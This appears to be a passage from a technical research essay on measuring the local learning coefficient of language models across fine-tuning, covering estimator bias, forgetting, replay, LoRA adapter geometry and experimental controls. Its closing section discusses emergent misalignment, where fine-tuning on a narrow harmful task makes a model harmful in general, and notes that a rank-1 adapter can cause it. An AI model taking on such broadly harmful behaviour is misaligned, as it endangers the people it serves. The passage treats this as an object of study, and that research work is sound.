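As in the two-parameter model, a slope in the loss can lower an estimate by about $n\beta$ times the excess loss, so numbers like these could arise without any change in complexity. Suppose $n\beta=100$, the LLC at the minimum is 55, and the base model's loss on the dialogues is 0.15 above the minimum. The base estimate would then be about 40. If fine-tuning removed the excess loss, the estimate would rise to 55, which would account for the whole +15. On web text, an increase of 0.02 in the loss could account for the −2.

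Sampling noise matters too. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) repeated its LLC estimates five times at three checkpoints of a small model and found that the standard deviation was less than 5% of the mean. If each of the four estimates above had an independent error of 5%, the standard errors would be:

| Quantity | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Change on pretraining data | −2 | 7.0 |
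| Change on fine-tuning data | +15 | 3.4 |
| Difference of differences | 17 | 7.8 |

The change on the dialogues would be clear, the change on web text would be indistinguishable from zero, and the 17 would be only a little over two standard errors from zero. These figures reflect only repeated sampling around the same weights. Measuring how much the result varies between trained models would require several fine-tuning runs with different random seeds.

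### Forgetting and the pretraining column

The value for the fine-tuned model on web text is meaningful only if the model has forgotten little. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured this forgetting directly in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and fine-tuned them on mathematics, code, question answering and text classification. They then measured the models' perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on C4.

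Perplexity on C4 rose after fine-tuning, and it rose more at higher learning rates. At a fixed learning rate, it also rose more for models that had been pretrained longer. When the learning rate was high enough, this larger increase outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining, so the models pretrained longest had higher perplexity on C4 than models pretrained for less time.

Adding random Gaussian noise to the weights had the same effect. Noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. This experiment is close to an LLC estimate with very strong localization, so it suggests that such an estimate on pretraining data would tend to increase during pretraining. However, Springer and colleagues scaled the noise differently for different weights and reported perplexity rather than loss.

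The pretraining column therefore most needs checking for models with long pretraining. The evidence at larger scale is mixed. Springer and colleagues found that OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following after instruction tuning when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. They did not see such a decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. These benchmark scores don't measure the slope of the pretraining loss.

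A rough test is to multiply the rise in loss on fresh web text by $n\beta$ and compare the result with the change one wants to interpret. If the loss rises by 0.002 and $n\beta=100$, the likely bias is about 0.2, which is small beside a change of −2. If the loss rises by 0.05, the bias is about 5, which is too large to interpret that change. The test assumes that the sampler can reach weights about as good on web text as the base model's.

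The gradient provides a second test. Because of sampling noise, its length on a finite sample is never zero, even at a perfect minimum. To correct for this, one can compute the gradient on two independent samples and take the dot product of the two vectors, which on average equals the squared length of the true gradient.

The pretraining data are often unavailable. Other web text can replace them, but even the base weights may not minimize the loss on that text. Researchers should therefore run the same gradient test on the base model before attributing a nonzero gradient at the fine-tuned weights to forgetting.

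The timing of the measurement may also matter. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fast suppression of old behavior from a slower drift in the model's internal representations. Part of its theory uses a model whose pretrained features stay fixed while a linear output layer adapts to the new data, so the old answers can disappear even though the features that produced them remain. Estimating the LLC at several points during fine-tuning would show whether it changes along with the early loss of old behavior or only later.

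### Replay and other ways to limit forgetting

The most direct way to keep the pretraining loss near a minimum is to replay pretraining data during fine-tuning. The safest choice is then to estimate the coefficient on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data, in the proportions used for training.

Replay need not make the model worse at the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million parameters with 4 million tokens of target data and 4 billion tokens in total. They mixed different shares of C4 into the fine-tuning stage and measured the loss on held-out target data. The best share of replay reduced that loss as much as the following increases in target data would have done without replay:

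| Target data | Equivalent increase in target data |
|---|---|
| Flan (instruction following) | 1.87 times |
| FineMath (mathematics) | 1.49 times |
| StarCoder (code) | 1.09 times |

They also fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, where replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by about 2%. In the Basque experiment, they used a public substitute for Llama's pretraining data, which they didn't have. They measured performance on the new tasks, so their results don't show how far replay reduces the rise in pretraining loss.

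In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 135 million and one billion parameters on C4, trained them on a second dataset, such as texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on a third, such as texts about chemistry. After fine-tuning, they measured each model's loss on held-out data from all three stages.

Mixing some of the music data into pretraining barely changed the loss on music right after the second stage, but after the chemistry stage, the models with this early exposure retained more of their performance on music. They also achieved better combinations of losses on web text and the new data. Using replay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) in the second stage improved retention further.

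These results suggest a test for the LLC. Two models can have almost the same loss on music and still differ in how much they will forget. One could estimate their LLCs on the music data before the chemistry stage, predict which will forget more, and then fine-tune both. A correct prediction would show that the LLC provides information that the loss doesn't, and would be the kind of prospective evidence that *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds missing. A baseline that takes little compute would be the rise in loss under random noise, which tracked sensitivity to fine-tuning in the experiments by Springer and colleagues.

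Another approach is to penalize the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of the base model. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared this penalty with mixing safety data into narrow fine-tuning. The penalty interfered with learning a synthetic arithmetic task that required behavior very different from the base model's. Mixing in safety data avoided that problem, but answers tended to become less coherent as the share of safety data grew. Because the KL penalty is part of the loss minimized in fine-tuning, the loss used to estimate the LLC should include it along with the loss on the dialogues, with the same weight as in training.

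### What an adapter LLC can measure

Restricting the estimate to the adapter seems attractive because fine-tuning changed nothing else and the estimate takes much less compute. A 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix has 4,194,304 weights, while the matrices $A$ and $B$ of a rank 8 adapter have 32,768 together.

Some of those 32,768 parameters are redundant. For any invertible 8-by-8 matrix $g$, replacing $A$ with $gA$ and $B$ with $Bg^{-1}$ leaves the product $BA$ unchanged. This removes 64 directions, so the data can constrain at most

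$$r(m+d-r) = 8\,(2048+2048-8) = 32{,}704$$

of them, where $m$ and $d$ are the dimensions of the matrix. The adapter's LLC can therefore be at most 16,352, half that number. The corresponding limit for the full matrix is 2,097,152. An LLC of 10,000 would be close to the limit for the adapter but tiny for the full matrix, so the two kinds of value aren't comparable.

Using adapter coordinates for both the base and fine-tuned models causes a less obvious problem. LoRA usually starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero, and small changes to $A$ have no effect while $B$ stays at zero. Only the 16,384 entries of $B$ can contribute to the local learning coefficient at this starting point, which limits it to half that number, 8,192.

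Ferry and colleagues show that, when the data constrain every relevant change to the matrix, the LLC follows a known formula for reduced-rank regression. This table applies their formula to the example, giving the lowest LLC among all adapters that produce an update of a certain rank:

| Rank of the update $BA$ | LLC of a rank-8 adapter |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 8,184 |
| 1 | 9,206 |
| 4 | 12,270 |
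| 8 | 16,352 |

The adapter's LLC can thus double because of how LoRA represents the update, even if the data constrain the matrix exactly as tightly before and after fine-tuning. An estimate may fall between these values. For example, if one part of a rank-8 update is large and the other seven are tiny, a sampler at finite settings may hardly distinguish it from a rank-1 update.

The frozen network and the evaluation data also affect the adapter's LLC. An update's effect on the predictions depends on which inputs reach the adapted layer and how sensitive the later layers are to its output. Ferry and colleagues combine these two factors into a matrix that determines which updates affect the predictions on the evaluation data. In one of their examples, a rank-1 adapter changes only the top-left entry of a 2-by-2 matrix. Its LLC is 3/2 if all four entries affect the predictions, but 1 if the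 top-right entry has no effect. Switching from dialogues to web text can make such an entry affect the predictions again, even if the adapter stays the same.

Their experiments on small networks agree with this. They pretrained networks on upright handwritten digits, then fitted rank-8 adapters to 500 digits rotated by 25 degrees, adapting one layer at a time. For a network with four hidden layers, the formula's limits are 320 for the first layer and 160 for each of the others. All the estimates were far below these limits and decreased from the first layer to the last. The theory assumes that the network's output changes linearly with the update, and the error in this approximation grew during fine-tuning.

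In an artificial regression task where the adapter had rank 8 but the true update had rank 1, the LLC estimates were far higher than a quadratic approximation to the loss predicted. So counting curved directions with the Fisher information, which worked well at the settings used for Pythia-1B, could underestimate the LLC of an adapter whose rank is higher than its task needs.

### Using the same directions for both models

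Measuring the full matrix in both models would avoid the change of coordinates, but it brings back the problem of the minimum, even on the fine-tuning data. Let $G$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the whole matrix. LoRA training stops making progress when

$$GA^{\top}=0 \quad\text{and}\quad B^{\top}G=0 .$$

If $A$ and $B$ have full rank, these are 32,704 independent conditions on the more than four million entries of $G$. LoRA can't follow the slope in the remaining directions, so $G$ can still be far from zero. In that case, the full-matrix LLC on the dialogues may not exist, however long training continues.

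One solution is to choose a fixed set of directions and use it for both models. With $A$ and $B$ held at their trained values, the sampler varies two new matrices, $P$ and $Q$, in

$$W = W_0 + PA + BQ .$$

Here $W_0$ is $W_{\text{pre}}$ for the base model and $W_{\text{pre}}+BA$ for the fine-tuned one, and $P$ and $Q$ both start at zero. Both models now vary along the same 32,704 directions, so their learning coefficients have the same upper limit of 16,352. The two conditions above also guarantee that the training loss on the dialogues has no slope along these directions at the fine-tuned weights. Those weights could still be a saddle point, so it is still necessary to check the loss along the sampled path.

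This design measures only the directions along which the final adapter could easily change. Repeating it after replacing $A$ and $B$ with random matrices of the same size would show whether those directions are unusual. A rise of 15 along the adapter's directions and 1 along random ones would be better evidence of a change related to the dialogues than a rise of 15 along both.

Restricting the estimate to one attention head or one weight matrix would also give both models the same coordinates. But updates elsewhere in the network could change the estimate, as in Pythia-1B. The design with $P$ and $Q$ has the same limitation.

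### Controls

All estimates should use the same $n\beta$, localization strength, step size, batch size and number of draws, and should average the loss over scored tokens. Matching $\beta$ alone isn't enough, because the datasets differ in size. With $\beta=1$, the setting that *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* reports, $n\beta$ would be 2,000 for the dialogues and a million for a million web pages.

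Even with the same sampler settings, short chains may explore by different amounts, because a preconditioned sampler's steps depend on gradients, which can differ between the two models and between the two datasets. Recording how far each chain moved would show whether this happened.

It helps to repeat the estimates at several inverse temperatures. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* fits a line to estimates at different values of $n\beta$ and extrapolates to reduce the bias. Ferry and colleagues fit a curve to the average loss at different temperatures, because a straight line gave answers that depended on the temperatures chosen. If the sign of the difference of differences changes with $n\beta$, the result depends on the settings as much as on fine-tuning.

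The estimates should use dialogues held out from fine-tuning. A model can memorize two thousand dialogues, so a gradient test on the training dialogues could give a value close to zero even if the loss on new dialogues still had a slope. Kotha and Liang found that repeating the target data too many times raised the held-out loss.

Some changes would happen with any further training. To measure them, one can train the base model on more web text with the same number of steps, adapter rank, optimizer and learning rates. Kotha and Liang provide indirect evidence that restarting the optimizer matters. When they used a single learning-rate schedule for pretraining and fine-tuning, the same amount of target data became 2.77 to 9.92 times as effective. They think this is probably because the single schedule avoids resetting the optimizer and raising the learning rate again.

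Suppose this control model had estimates of 99 on web text and 46 on the dialogues. The fine-tuned model's estimates would then be 1 lower than the control's on web text and 9 higher on the dialogues. The difference of differences would fall from 17 to 10, and the other 7 would be an effect of further training in general.

A random change of equal size tests whether moving the weights in any direction would have the same effect. Springer and colleagues used Gaussian noise, but for LoRA it is better to replace each $BA$ with a random matrix of the same rank and singular values (the sizes of its separate components), because Gaussian noise would spread the change over all four million directions of the matrix. If the random update also lowered the estimate on web text by 2, that decrease would not be evidence about the dialogues.

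Finally, restoring the base weights in one component helps to locate a change. This is easy with LoRA, because one can switch off the adapter in a single layer. Suppose one layer gave these estimates on the dialogues:

| Adapter in this layer | Adapters in all other layers | Estimate for this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 5.0 |
| On | Off | 5.5 |
| Off | On | 7.5 |
| On | On | 8.0 |

The layer's own adapter adds 0.5 with or without the other adapters, which add 2.5, so most of the rise comes from outside the layer being measured. The two partly adapted models may not be at a minimum of the loss on the dialogues, so their losses and gradients should appear beside the estimates. Using each model's own predictions as targets would avoid the nonzero gradient, but the four models would then have different targets.

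### Comparing two fine-tuned models

Emergent misalignment allows a comparison between two fine-tuned models, without the base model. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn a narrow harmful task without becoming harmful in general, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. These results suggest that the general solution should have a lower LLC than the narrow one on the narrow dataset, although the measurements themselves are not LLCs.

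Both models could be at a minimum of the same fine-tuning loss, and if their adapters had the same rank, their local learning coefficients (LLCs) would have the same upper limit. This would remove the main problems of comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. The experiment could be small, because *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* shows that a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause the general behavior. For a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, such an adapter has 4,096 parameters and an LLC of at most 2,047.5.

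The narrow model may need an extra penalty during training to keep its behavior narrow. It might then not be at a minimum of the fine-tuning loss alone, and the slope of that loss would lower its estimated coefficient. This would work against the prediction that the general model has the lower coefficient, so a lower estimate for the general model would still be informative. If the narrow model had the lower estimate, one would have to rule out the slope as the cause before drawing a conclusion.

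An LLC on the narrow dataset could help explain why training favors one solution, but it would not show how either model behaves on other data. The two models differ mainly on unrelated questions, which may be rare in both web text and the fine-tuning data. To measure how easily changes to the weights disrupt the harmful behavior, we would need a separate set of such questions, with each model's own predictions as the target.
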